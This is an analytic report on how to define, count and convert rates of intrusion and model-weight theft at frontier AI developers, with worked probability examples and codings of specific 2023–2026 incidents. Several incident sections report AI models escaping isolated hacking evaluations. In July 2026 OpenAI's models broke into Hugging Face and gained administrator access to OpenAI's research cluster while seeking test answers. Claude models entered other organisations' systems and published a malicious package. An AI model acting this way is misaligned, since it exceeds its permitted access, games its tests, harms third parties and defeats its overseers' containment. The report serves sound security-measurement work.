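| The original five firms for six years | 7 ÷ 30 | 0.23 |
| The fifth firm starts training models only in year 4 | 7 ÷ 27 | 0.26 |
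| Ten intrusions elsewhere in one firm's parent company also count | 17 ÷ 30 | 0.57 |
| Five Chinese developers with no reported intrusions join | 7 ÷ 60 | 0.12 |

An AI developer should enter the list when it begins its first large pretraining run, because it has no large model to steal before then. A company that only adapts or hosts other firms' models stays off the list. A developer leaves the list when it closes or stops training models, but its earlier years remain in the data. For a list of frontier developers, the analyst can test capability every January, for example by checking whether a firm's best model beats every public one.

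The analyst should not add a firm because its breach made the news. If nobody had heard of the fifth firm until campaign C, adding it for year 6 alone would overstate its intrusion rate, recording one intrusion in one firm-year when the firm actually had one in six.

Cloud hosts and platforms such as Hugging Face don't need their own firm-years in an estimate for developers, because the rule for suppliers already covers them. Anyone estimating the risk to the whole AI supply chain would need to count hosts as firms and should report their rate separately.

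For a developer inside a larger company, such as Google or Alibaba, the list should include the AI unit and any systems it shares with the rest of the business. A break-in to the company-wide login system counts if it gives the attacker control of an AI researcher's account, but a break-in at an unrelated warehouse or shop doesn't. Without this limit, developers with large parent companies would look less secure than independent ones, mostly because they have more employees and computers.

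Whether to include Chinese developers depends on the question. A US agency worried about American models leaking abroad can leave them out, but a claim about "frontier AI developers" in general has to cover them. They also have models worth stealing, even though they may appear in the news mainly as suspects in distillation cases, such as those ThePrint reports. However, outsiders may hear little about intrusions at these companies. In the table, adding five firms with no reported intrusions halves the rate, and the analyst can't tell whether those firms were secure or had intrusions that went unreported. It is better to give Chinese developers a separate rate or mark their count as unknown.

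A breach rate has to count only breaches at the organisations in its denominator. Hu and colleagues report 8,344 breaches. Dividing these by three years for each of the 38,345 organisations would give 0.07 breaches per firm-year, more than five times the average yearly share of organisations breached, 1.31%. Some organisations may have had several breaches in a year, but the data also includes breaches at their suppliers, which probably account for much of the difference.

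News about AI developers can cause the same mismatch. DiMolfetta (2026), in *China-linked hackers posed as former US officials, Anthropic employee*, reports that hackers impersonated prominent people to approach US policy researchers and try to get into their cloud accounts. The headline mentions Anthropic, but the hackers targeted the researchers, so the case does not count as an intrusion at an AI developer.

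## Writing the definition down and testing it on known incidents

After choosing the stage, the proof, the date and the unit, an analyst needs to write these choices down so that someone else could apply them to a case the analyst never thought of. Real incidents test the written definition better than invented ones, because few of them fit the categories neatly.

### A filled-in specification

| Part | Entry |
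|---|---|
| Stage | Foothold is the main stage, with research network access and weight exfiltration in columns beside it |
| Asset | Any account, device or service of the developer; for exfiltration, a working copy of a model that beats every public one |
| Actor | Anyone acting without permission, including employees and AI models, with the type recorded |
| Victim | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, plus suppliers that hold their models |
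| Unit | Intrusions per firm-year |
| Time window | 1 January 2023 to 30 November 2026, by the date an intrusion first reached the stage, as known on 5 December 2026 |
| Standard of proof | Confirmed or probable, from the firm's own statement or detailed press reports |

Foothold is the main stage here because the public record holds too few deeper intrusions to say much about them.

### The clarity test

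Decision analysts check questions like this with the clarity test, usually credited to Ronald Howard of Stanford. The test involves an imaginary person who knows every fact about the world, including what each intruder did and saw, but doesn't know what the analyst had in mind. The question passes if that person could answer it without asking what any of the words mean.

Even someone who knew everything that happened in 2027 couldn't answer "Will an AI developer be compromised in 2027?" without asking whether a contractor's mailbox counts and whether Hugging Face is an AI developer. "Will anyone copy the complete weights of an OpenAI model to a machine that OpenAI doesn't control, without its permission, during 2027?" is much clearer. It leaves open which time zone decides when 2027 ends, but it's reasonable to stop refining a question once the remaining ambiguities are far less likely to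 affect the answer than the event is to happen.

The clarity test checks only whether a question's meaning is clear. An all-knowing person would know about a theft that nobody else had noticed, so a question can pass the test even if nobody can answer it in practice. Asking instead about something easier to observe, such as a public announcement, changes the question.

### What the LEAP survey asked

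The Forecasting Research Institute had this problem with its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which asks experts to forecast AI progress. The LEAP report said that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would best match a "rapid" progress scenario. After another reader complained, a blogger called titotal showed that the report had mixed up three questions. The main text described the first question below, a footnote described the second, and the experts had been asked the third.

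| Question | Answer from the same expert |
|---|---|
| What is the chance that progress will be rapid? | 23% |
| What is the chance that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice in 2030? | 36% |
| What percentage of the panel will choose "rapid" in 2030? | 35% |

The answers come from titotal's example of an expert who thinks rapid progress is 23% likely but doesn't entirely trust the panel. This expert gives the panel a 90% chance of choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid and a 20% chance if it isn't. The second answer is therefore 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or 36%.

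For the third, suppose that 49 of 57 panellists would choose "rapid" in the first case and 11 in the second. (The post gives 13 at one point, but its results match 11.) The average, weighted by the expert's beliefs, is about 20 panellists, or 35% of the panel. This is the best answer if the survey scores forecasts by squared error, as LEAP does. If it scored them by absolute error, the best answer would be about 20%, even though the expert's beliefs would be the same.

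The institute corrected the report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose "rapid". It also defended asking about the panel's votes, because anyone can count them and there is no objective way to score a forecast of whether progress "was rapid". That is a fair reason, and the problem affects only one of 18 questions. But even with the correction, we can't tell which question the respondents thought they were answering. The question was three and a half pages long, and at least one respondent, an experienced forecaster, admitted misreading it.

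A survey about weight theft could easily repeat the mistake. "Will thieves take a developer's weights?", "Will the public learn of a theft?" and "What share of developers will lose weights?" sound alike but have different answers. The remedy titotal proposes would work here too. The survey would ask directly for the belief, then ask a separate question that somebody can score.

### Having two people code the same incidents

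Whoever writes a rule is a poor judge of whether it is clear, because they already know what it is supposed to mean. A better check is to have two people code every incident from the same specification and documents, without talking to each other.

The share of matching answers can be flattering when the event is rare. Suppose the two coders read 20 incidents, each finds research network access in two, and they agree on only one of those. They still match on 18 of the 20, or 90%, mostly because both wrote "no" for the easy cases. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, removes the agreement that chance alone would produce:

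kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Each coder says "yes" 10% of the time, so by chance they would match in 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9, or 82%, of cases. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18, or 0.44, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. With so few cases, this figure is rough, and the disagreements are more useful than the score.

If the two coders disagree because one overlooked a sentence in a document, the rule doesn't need to change. If both read the same sentence and drew different conclusions, the analyst should rewrite the rule and have both recode every incident, since a change made for one case can alter the verdict on another. If they disagree because the documents leave out a fact, rewriting the rule won't help, and the right entry is "unknown".

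### Intrusions from outside

The 2023 intrusion at OpenAI is easy to classify. *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* (Jackson, 2024) reports that a hacker took details about the design of OpenAI's technology from a forum where employees discussed confidential work, but didn't get into the systems where the company houses and builds its AI. The intrusion therefore counts as a foothold, but not as research network access or weight theft. If the asset line had covered algorithmic insights, it would also count as a loss of those.

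The evidence comes from anonymous sources who spoke to The New York Times, so "probable" is a fairer grade than "confirmed". OpenAI's executives told staff and the board about the incident in April 2023 but didn't tell the public. They also didn't tell law enforcement, because they saw no link to a foreign government. Fortune (2024) describes the target as internal messaging systems rather than a forum, which doesn't change the verdict.

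The Microsoft incident is harder to classify. The company said in January 2024 that a Russian state group had been reading some of its corporate email since late November, including that of senior leaders and security and legal staff. It then had no evidence that the group had reached its AI systems. In March it said the group had since entered some source code repositories and internal systems.

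The group had clearly broken into Microsoft, but the specification covers only the AI unit and the systems it shares with the rest of the company. Email is one of those systems, but a break-in to a shared system counts only if the attacker gains control of an AI researcher's account. Microsoft's statements don't establish whether that happened or which internal systems the group entered. The wording passes the clarity test, since an all-knowing person would know whose mailboxes the group opened. The facts are missing, so both the foothold and the research network access are recorded as "unknown". Anyone who thinks a state reading the chief executives' email should count, whatever team they belong to, can change the victim line to include it.

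In May 2026, one campaign reached two developers on the list. Criminals put malicious code in TanStack, a set of free tools that many programmers build into their software. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) describes malware on two employees' devices and the theft of "limited credential material" from code repositories. The company found no evidence that the attackers had compromised its production systems or intellectual property, or misused the credentials. It still replaced the certificates that prove its apps are genuine, which forced Mac users to update. Under the rules, this intrusion counts as one foothold and nothing more, because the repositories aren't on the list of research systems.

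Mistral (2026) traced its part of the campaign to one developer's device and found no effect on its global infrastructure. But for a few hours, the attackers' worm also published tampered versions of the software that Mistral's customers use to connect to its models. According to TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online*, the company confirmed that the criminals had compromised a system for managing its code, but stressed that the affected data wasn't part of its core code. A coder who read only Mistral's advisory would have missed the compromise of that system, but the verdict is a foothold either way. Any footholds among customers who installed the tampered software belong in those customers' counts.

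Two coders would probably disagree about the Claude Mythos case. Mythos is a series of Anthropic models with strong hacking abilities, and the company at first limited who could use the preview version. In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that a small group had been using the preview without permission since its release. Fortune (2026) reports that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and that information from an earlier breach at Mercor, an AI training company, helped the group find the model. According to The Next Web, the group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. The group apparently hadn't used the model for cyberattacks.

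Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments" and had no evidence that the access had gone beyond that environment or affected its core systems. One coder could call this a foothold, because people were using access meant for somebody else. Another could call it a supplier breach, which counts only if the supplier holds the developer's models. The correct coding depends on who issued the account and whether the model was in the vendor's environment, so the foothold and the research network access are both coded "unknown".

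Nothing suggests that the group copied the weights, but it did use the model, which the restrictions were supposed to prevent. None of the three stages covers that. An estimate meant to inform decisions about misuse needs a fourth column for unauthorised use of a restricted model, where Mythos would be a clear "yes".

How to count another case from Anthropic depends on whether the company gave permission. AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026), an aggregator's summary, reports that researchers from a group called Cathedral used an AI agent to get into the company's sales, human resources and IT systems. They saw meeting notes, pay details and Slack messages. Anthropic said that the researchers hadn't accessed source code or weights, that its monitoring had caught some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it had closed the access the same day.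 The case belongs with the results of hired testers if Anthropic agreed to the test in advance, and otherwise counts as a foothold, however good the researchers' intentions were. The summary doesn't make clear whether Anthropic agreed, so the foothold is recorded as "unknown".

The October 2026 breaches at Fireworks don't meet the victim line of the definition because the company isn't on the list of developers. Greig reports that in the second breach, the criminals reached Fireworks' development machines through a cloud provider. The same access at a listed developer might have counted as research network access.

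### Zero, one or two compromises in July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of very difficult hacking exercises. The models were supposed to be isolated from the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they got out, worked together without authorisation, and searched other companies' systems for the answers.

At Hugging Face, the models ran code on dozens of servers, gained full control of one, and obtained some private data and credentials. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets. Meanwhile, the models were breaking into OpenAI's own infrastructure, and by 19 July they had full administrator access to a research cluster that supported its virtual machines. OpenAI said the events hadn't affected customer data or its products, and its account reports no copying of weights.

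How many AI developers did this compromise? The answer depends on two lines of the specification.

| Rule | OpenAI | Hugging Face | Developers compromised |
|---|---|---|---|
| A firm's own models can't compromise it, and hosting platforms aren't developers | No | No | 0 |
| A firm's own models can compromise it, and hosting platforms aren't developers | Yes | No | 1 |
| A firm's own models can't compromise it, and Hugging Face is a developer | No | Yes | 1 |
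| A firm's own models can compromise it, and Hugging Face is a developer | Yes | Yes | 2 |

Two analysts could therefore both report a count of one and mean different companies. Hugging Face has trained some language models, so there is a case for calling it a developer, but it mainly hosts other people's work and the specification excludes it.

The argument for counting zero compromises is that nobody attacked OpenAI. The models were its own property, running on its own computers in a test it had started, and what they did may be unrelated to a spy agency's chances of getting in. Zero is therefore the right count for an estimate of espionage. One is better for an estimate of whether a developer can keep its research systems under control, because OpenAI had built barriers between the models and those systems, and the barriers failed. The count under the specification is one, with the firm's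 own model recorded as the actor, because the specification lists AI models as possible actors.

The incident also exposes two faults in the rules. The test for research network access is whether an "outsider" logged in to a research system or ran code there. An AI model being evaluated is hardly an outsider, and it runs on research systems by design, so the test contradicts the actor line. The test should be whether anyone reached a research system that they had no permission to use, and under that wording the cluster counts.

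The other fault is in how the definition counts repeat intrusions. OpenAI's security team opened an incident on 5 July, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the affected service, but by 8 July the models had found new ways out. An attacker's return by a new route normally counts as a second intrusion. But OpenAI didn't yet understand what it was evicting, and it kept starting new test runs, each with fresh copies of the models. The simplest fix seems to be a rule that an intrusion by a firm's own models lasts until the firm stops the runs, which makes this one intrusion.

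Even the date of discovery is unclear. One OpenAI team noticed disallowed internet access in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and that on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue. The alert that led to the full investigation came on 19 July. "When the firm first learned of it" could mean any of these dates, so the rule should specify the day somebody at the firm first recognised that the access was unauthorised. The choice doesn't affect an annual count here because all three dates fall in 2026, but it would if they fell in different years.

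The verdict also changed within a week. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose AI was responsible, and OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that the AI was its own. A coder working on 17 July would have recorded an unknown attacker at Hugging Face and nothing at OpenAI.

Modal, a cloud platform, does not count toward any of these totals. The models took over a testing environment that a customer ran on Modal and launched attacks from it. In Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Accessed Cloud Platform Before Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Modal's technology chief says the customer had left the environment open to anyone on the internet and "Modal's platform wasn't compromised". The victim was therefore the customer, whom nobody has named. If the customer turned out to be a developer on the list, the count would rise by one.

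An estimate for the whole AI supply chain would include more. OpenAI also found that the models had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four services besides Hugging Face. The models used one account to relay traffic and another to store data, and only read the contents of the other two.

### When a developer's models break in elsewhere

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems. A fourth, from January 2026, became known in August. In all four, Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the setup had left it connected.

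None of these incidents is a compromise of Anthropic. The victims were other organisations, and Anthropic says these tests run on dedicated infrastructure with no access to its sensitive internal systems. The incidents belong in a separate count of intrusions by a developer's models, which measures how well the developer contains its AI. The July episode belongs in both counts, because OpenAI's models broke into OpenAI as well as Hugging Face.

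The harm varied. In the most serious of the first three incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of an organisation's production data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed within about an hour, and then used stolen credentials to get further into a security company's systems. In the third, an internal research model broke into another organisation's application but stopped when it identified the target as real. The January case involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

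Even this small set has several possible totals. Anthropic counts four incidents, but one of them consisted of four test runs against the same target, which makes seven runs. The first three incidents account for six of the 141,006 runs that the company reviewed, a rate of about one per 23,500 test runs rather than a rate per year.

Including the fourth case would require a larger denominator, because it came from transcripts that the first review had missed. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, many from outside cybersecurity, and found no other case as severe. Dividing four by 481 million would be misleading, because in most of those transcripts the model had little opportunity to break into anything.

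The total also depends on who ran the test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. This case might belong in a count of intrusions by Anthropic's models, but not in a count of failures in Anthropic's own testing.

### The incidents against the definitions

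The six developers on the list provide 23 firm-years. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI each contribute the full 47 months. Mistral contributes 41 because its first large training run is assumed to have started around July 2023. A zero below means that, on present evidence, the incident adds nothing under that definition.

| Incident | Foothold by outsiders | Foothold by anyone, including the firm's own models | Research network access | Weight theft |
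|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI forum, 2023 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Microsoft email, from November 2023 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 0 |
| Claude Mythos, April 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 0 |
| OpenAI, TanStack campaign, May 2026 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral, TanStack campaign, May 2026 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI, by its own models, July 2026 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Hugging Face and Modal's customer, July 2026 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
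| Anthropic's models in other firms, 2026 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic, Cathedral researchers, October 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | 0 | 0 |
| Fireworks, October 2026 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total, known only** | **3** | **4** | **1** | **0** |
| **Total, if every unknown counts** | **6** | **7** | **3** | **0** |
| **Rate per firm-year** | **0.13 to 0.26** | **0.17 to 0.30** | **0.04 to 0.13** | **0** |

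The LLaMA and Mistral leaks would both be counted in the last column if it covered leaks as well as theft. Linwei Ding's removal of documents from Google does not add to the counts, because he already had an account and took no weights.

Counting the unknown cases doubles the rate of footholds by outsiders, which matters more than whether OpenAI's own models count. For research network access, OpenAI's models caused the only known case, so an analyst who excludes them would report zero. Adding Anthropic's four incidents by mistake would raise the known total in the second column from four to eight.

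Three events are also very few, and they weren't independent, since two came from the TanStack campaign. Even if they had been, the 95% interval for the known rate of footholds by outsiders would run from 0.03 to 0.38 per firm-year. The interval for weight theft runs from zero to 0.16.

The choice of firms is also open to criticism. An analyst who listed only OpenAI and Mistral, the two developers with known footholds, would get three in 7.3 firm-years, or 0.41 per firm-year, three times as high. Including Google and Meta lowers the rate partly because they have no rows in the table, though a longer search might well find incidents at those firms. It would also add incidents at firms already in the table, since OpenAI's statement about TanStack mentions an earlier supply-chain incident that would need its own row.

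The known totals are a lower bound on the true number of incidents. A public count at the end of 2023 would have missed the OpenAI forum breach. Victims can also be unaware of an intrusion. When Anthropic tried to contact the organisations whose systems its models had entered, the two it reached hadn't noticed the intrusions.

The lower bound applies to the number of past intrusions. The underlying rate could still be lower than 0.13 if these developers had an unlucky few years, so the interval starts at 0.03. The higher totals count every unknown case, but they are not an upper bound because they include only incidents that somebody noticed and made public.

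## Converting a figure from one definition to another

The public record of the six developers gives a rough rate of footholds, but it contains no weight thefts. Anyone who needs a theft rate therefore has to estimate it from more common events. Comparing two published figures also usually requires converting at least one of them. Some of these conversions need only simple arithmetic, but others depend on facts that nobody has.

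### From footholds to thefts

An outsider who steals weights from a developer's own systems normally gains a foothold, reaches the research network and then copies the weights out. This gives a chain:

rate of weight theft = rate of footholds × P(research access given a foothold) × P(exfiltration given research access)

Here P(B given A) is the chance of B in cases where A has happened. Suppose a developer suffers 0.5 footholds per firm-year, one foothold in ten leads to research network access, and one in five intruders with that access steals the weights. Over 200 firm-years, these rates would mean about 100 footholds, ten cases of research network access and two thefts. The numbers here and in the examples below are invented unless they come from a named source.

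| Stage | Rate per firm-year | Chance of at least one in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Foothold | 0.5 | 39% |
| Research network access | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 | 4.9% |
| Weight exfiltration | 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01 | 1.0% |

The conversion to a probability should come after the rates are multiplied, because the 39% counts a firm with two footholds only once. Starting from the 39% would give 0.39 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.8%, which is a fifth too low.

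For more firms or a longer period, the analyst should first add up the exposure in firm-years. Five such firms over five years make 25 firm-years. At 0.01 thefts per firm-year, the expected number of thefts is 0.25, and the chance of at least one is 1 − exp(−0.25), or 22%.

A forecasting question about publicly confirmed theft requires multiplying by one more factor, the chance that the public learns of a theft within the time window. If that chance is one in three, the annual figure for one firm falls from 1.0% to 0.3%.

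Errors in the factors also multiply. If each of the three factors in the original chain could be three times too high or too low, and all three were wrong in the same direction, the theft rate would be off by a factor of 27. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the equivalent range is a factor of about seven either way. The "1%" could still mean anything from one theft every 15 years to one every 670. The last factor is the hardest to estimate, because the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed thefts to base it on.

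### From one firm to the whole industry

The 22% is based on the assumption that thefts at different firms are independent. If every theft campaign instead hit all five firms, each firm would still lose its weights at a rate of 0.01 a year, and the expected number of thefts over five years would still be 0.25. But the thefts would come five at a time, so the chance of at least one theft in five years would be only 1 − exp(−0.05), or about 5%.

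| How the thefts are related | Expected thefts in five years | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 0.25 | 22% |
| Half of each firm's risk comes from campaigns that hit all five | 0.25 | 14% |
| Every campaign hits all five | 0.25 | 4.9% |

In the bottom row, a theft is much less likely but takes the models of every developer at once.

*Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (Shaffer and Voicu, 2026) makes the same point about hundreds of computers behind one vulnerable gateway. The shared gateway doesn't change the expected number of break-ins, but it makes them tend to happen together. In the paper's numerical example, fifteen flaws in the same web software each have a 2% chance of exploitation. Treating the flaws as independent gives a 26% chance that attackers exploit at least one, while treating the software as a single unit gives 2%, about 13 times lower.

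Dependence can also be milder than this. *Modeling and Pricing Cyber Insurance* (Awiszus, Knispel and colleagues, 2022) separates incidents that spread from firm to firm, such as worms, from incidents with a common cause, such as a flaw in software that many firms use. For incidents with a common cause, it suggests a model in which the rate varies at random. If attackers know of a flaw in software that all five developers use in one year out of ten, and each firm's theft rate is 0.1 in that year and zero in the others, the average rate is still 0.01.

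In that model, the chance of at least one theft in five years is 18%, close to the 22% under independence, but the chance of two or more thefts in the same year rises from 0.12% to 0.9%. A forecaster asked whether any theft will happen could reasonably ignore the common cause, but an insurer covering all five firms that did the same would badly underestimate its chance of paying out twice in a year.

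Converting an industry figure back to one firm has the same problem. Suppose the published chance of at least one theft among five similar developers in five years is 22%. The annual chance for one developer is then 1.0% if the thefts are independent and 4.9% if every campaign hits all five.

### From one attempt to a year

Some estimates give the chance that a single attempt succeeds. If that chance is p and the firm faces n independent attempts in a year, then:

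chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 2%, one attempt a year gives a 2% chance of at least one success that year, ten attempts give 18% and 100 give 87%. The same per-attempt figure could therefore describe a firm that is fairly safe or one that is very likely to be compromised. RAND's scores for how likely an operation is to succeed are per-attempt figures.

But n is usually unknown. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* found little data on how many attackers there are or how often each one tries, because attackers don't publish their failures and targets can report only the attacks they detect. When nine security experts estimated how AI would change a ransomware scenario, they disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. This may be partly because a probability can't exceed one, while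 an estimate of the number of attackers has no upper limit.

The unit of p must also match the unit of n, since a 2% chance per phishing campaign is very different from a 2% chance per email. In its model of criminals who send phishing emails, *Toward Quantitative Modeling* treats preparing a campaign as certain to succeed and starts its chain of probabilities at the individual target.

Attempts may not be independent, either. If the 2% means that one attacker in fifty has a method that works, an attacker without one can try 100 times and still fail. An attacker's chance of success after 100 tries would then be close to 2%, not 87%. The formula suits attempts by separate attackers with different methods better.

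The formula also affects claims about defences. Suppose a firm has a 90% chance of a foothold in a year and installs a control that blocks half of all attempts. Shaffer and Voicu's per-attempt formula puts the remaining chance at 1 − (1 − 0.9)^0.5, or 68%, because attackers who fail once can try again. Halving the original figure would give 45%. Shaffer and Voicu's own model uses this simpler multiplication because it is easier to work with, and they acknowledge that it can understate the remaining risk. For a theft with an annual chance of 1%, both methods give about 0.5%, so the choice matters mainly for footholds.

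### When attackers differ

The ratios in the chain are averages over everyone who breaks in, and attackers differ a lot. The table splits the original example into two groups.

| | Criminals | States | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Footholds per firm-year | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Chance of research access given a foothold | 5% | 30% | 10% |
| Chance of exfiltration given research access | 5% | 30% | 20% |
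| Thefts per firm-year | 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.01 |

States account for a fifth of the footholds and nine-tenths of the thefts. An analyst who learned the ratios from criminal cases, perhaps because victims report those more often, would estimate that 0.25% of footholds end in theft (5% × 5%). Applying that rate to all 0.5 footholds per firm-year gives 0.00125 thefts instead of 0.01, which is eight times too low. Applying it to the states' footholds alone gives 0.00025 instead of 0.009, which is 36 times too low.

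An analyst could make a less obvious error in the third row. Weighting the two groups by their footholds would give an average exfiltration chance of 10%, but the correct figure is 20%, because states make up three-fifths of the intruders who reach the research network. If the analyst asked experts about a typical attacker at each step, they might say 10% both times, and the estimated theft rate would be half the true value. The analyst should instead ask about the intruders who have already reached that step. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) conditions each probability on the success of the previous steps, and suggests adding attacker skill to a model as a common cause of success at several steps.

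Even correct averages go out of date when the mix of attackers changes:

| Change | Footholds per firm-year | Thefts predicted from the old ratios | Actual thefts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals double their footholds | 0.9 | 0.018 | 0.011 |
| States double their footholds | 0.6 | 0.012 | 0.019 |

The second row is more worrying because the theft rate nearly doubles while the foothold count rises by only a fifth, which a security team could easily attribute to chance.

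The best remedy is to run a separate chain for each type of attacker and add the resulting theft rates. *Toward Quantitative Modeling* does something similar, assigning each of its attack scenarios to one of RAND's five grades of attacking operation, which run from amateur attempts to the top-priority operations of the most capable states. But each chain is then based on fewer cases, and the chain for states, which matters most here, probably has the fewest.

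Some criminals fit neither column because they do only part of an attack. Access brokers, for example, break into firms and sell the stolen credentials. A broker's access to an AI developer might be very unlikely to lead to weight theft until a state buys it, and likely afterward. *Toward Quantitative Modeling* includes such a scenario but had to make rough assumptions about what the buyers did next. It suggests joining the model of the broker to a model of the buyer, which would also make sense for weight theft.

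### Skipped stages and interrupted intrusions

An employee who is allowed to use the weights can steal them without gaining a foothold, so that theft has a rate of zero in the chain. Insider theft needs its own rate. If insiders steal weights 0.005 times per firm-year, the total in the example rises from 0.01 to 0.015. Thefts from a cloud host need a separate rate for the same reason.

Leaving insiders out also exaggerates the benefit of some defences. The Open Group's *Risk Taxonomy (O-RT)* points out that antivirus software does not protect a payment system from a fraudulent employee. Similarly, stronger barriers around the research network might halve thefts by outsiders, from 0.01 to 0.005. But total thefts would fall by only a third, from 0.015 to 0.01, because insiders are already behind the barriers.

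A single stage can have several routes through it. Suppose an intruder could reach the research network with stolen credentials, which works 30% of the time, or through a software flaw, which works 20% of the time. If the intruder can try both independently, Murray and colleagues' formula gives a chance of 1 − 0.7 × 0.8, or 44%, not the 50% obtained by adding the two. If a failed attempt would give the intruder away, leaving time for only one route, the chance is at most 30%.

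The ratios also depend on how quickly the firm finds and removes intruders. Suppose copying the weights out takes ten days, and the security team has a 5% chance each day of finding and removing the intruder. About 60% of intruders last the ten days, and if a third of those succeed, the chance of exfiltration is the 20% in the original example. If better monitoring raises the daily chance of removal to 10%, only about 35% of intruders last ten days, and the chance of exfiltration drops to 12%. The theft rate falls by more than 40%, although footholds and research network access are as common as before.

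An analyst who takes a ratio from real intrusions shouldn't multiply it by the chance of escaping detection, because the ratio already leaves out intruders who got caught. *Toward Quantitative Modeling* avoids this double counting by sometimes treating it as certain that attackers evade defences, when the other steps already include the effect of evasion.

Ratios from other industries are an unreliable shortcut, since those from SolarWinds and the breach reports ranged from 1.4 to about 2,900. Even a ratio between the same stages might not apply to AI developers. A file of customer records can be small enough to leave a company unnoticed, while a frontier model takes up terabytes, so exfiltration is probably less likely to succeed for weights. But a state that wants a particular model may keep trying long after an ordinary data thief would have moved on to an easier victim.

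An outside ratio can still be a starting point. Shaffer and Voicu start from expert opinion about how well a defence works and update it with local results, and the same arithmetic works for a stage ratio. An analyst might start with a 10% chance that a foothold leads to research network access, and treat this as equivalent to ten past footholds, one of which led there. In the earlier invented record of 30 firm-years, three of 12 footholds led to research network access. Adding the two gives four in 22, or 18%.

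For exfiltration, the analyst might start with a guess of one in five. The same record has no thefts in three cases, which lowers the estimate to one in eight, or 12.5%. But that figure still depends mostly on the original guess, and the analyst should say so when reporting it.

Tests by hired attackers can supply more cases. They also avoid a bias in ordinary security logs, which omit attacks that the system didn't detect. In Shaffer and Voicu's example, a control that stops 70% of attacks but doesn't detect the other 30% looks almost perfect in its own logs. Testers know which attacks they tried, so they can count the ones the control missed. However, automated tests use known techniques, and a state using a new one would probably get further.

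### How existing methods make these conversions

The FAIR Institute's *Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) Model* (2025) distinguishes a threat event, an act that could cause a loss, from a loss event, an act that does. Susceptibility is the chance that a threat event becomes a loss event. FAIR requires the analyst to specify the type of harm, which is very useful here because the harm determines how a foothold is classified. A foothold is a loss event if the harm is unauthorised access to an account. If the harm is weight theft, the foothold can be treated as the threat event, with a susceptibility of 0.1 × 0.2, or 2%. Multiplying 0.5 footholds by 2% gives 0.01, the same result as the chain.

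The Open Group, which publishes its own version of the FAIR taxonomy, describes two ways to estimate susceptibility. One is to observe the fraction of threat events that become loss events, which is hard for weight theft. The other is to compare the attackers' capability with the strength of the defences, both ranked against attackers in general. A defence at the 80th percentile would stop four out of five attackers drawn at random from that population. But it might stop none of the top tenth, and AI developers probably attract more than their share of those. The Open Group therefore compares defences with the group of attackers under study.

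The FAIR Institute also lets analysts describe an event that happens once in 20 years as having a 5% chance of happening in the next 12 months. This is close enough for such a rare event, since the exact conversion gives 4.9%.

Shaffer and Voicu's model begins further back, with a public score for each known software flaw that estimates the chance of exploitation in the next 30 days. They convert that chance, P, into a daily rate:

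daily rate = −ln(1 − P) / 30

Here ln is the natural logarithm, which reverses exp. A flaw with a 2% chance of being exploited in 30 days has a 22% chance over a year if the rate stays constant. But attackers tend to lose interest in a flaw as it ages. Shaffer and Voicu fitted a declining rate to 1,362 entries in a US government catalogue of exploited flaws. With that rate, the same flaw would have about a 9% chance in its first year. Converting an estimate to a different period can therefore put it off by more than a factor of two, even when the stage and the firm stay the same.

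Adding up the rates for all of a firm's flaws gives the expected number of exploit events. This is at best part of a foothold rate, because it leaves out phishing, stolen passwords and poisoned software updates. Shaffer and Voicu propose two more conversions, based on FAIR, to estimate incidents important enough for a public company to report to investors. The first goes from exploits to threat events, and the second from threat events to material losses. Each conversion would use a ratio that starts from an industry figure and changes with the firm's own experience. They leave this to future work and give no values for the ratios, so an analyst of AI developers can use only the structure.

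Murray and colleagues go all the way from attackers to harm, in six steps:

1. Choose the attack scenarios.
2. Break each scenario into parts that experts can estimate.
3. Estimate the risk without AI.
4. Pick indicators of AI ability, such as benchmark scores.
5. Estimate how AI at each level of ability would change each part.
6. Combine the parts into a total.

They calculate the frequency of successful attacks much as FAIR does, but split the number of attempts into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each one makes. Four groups that each make five attempts a year on a developer, with a 0.05% chance of success per attempt, would again give 0.01 thefts per firm-year.

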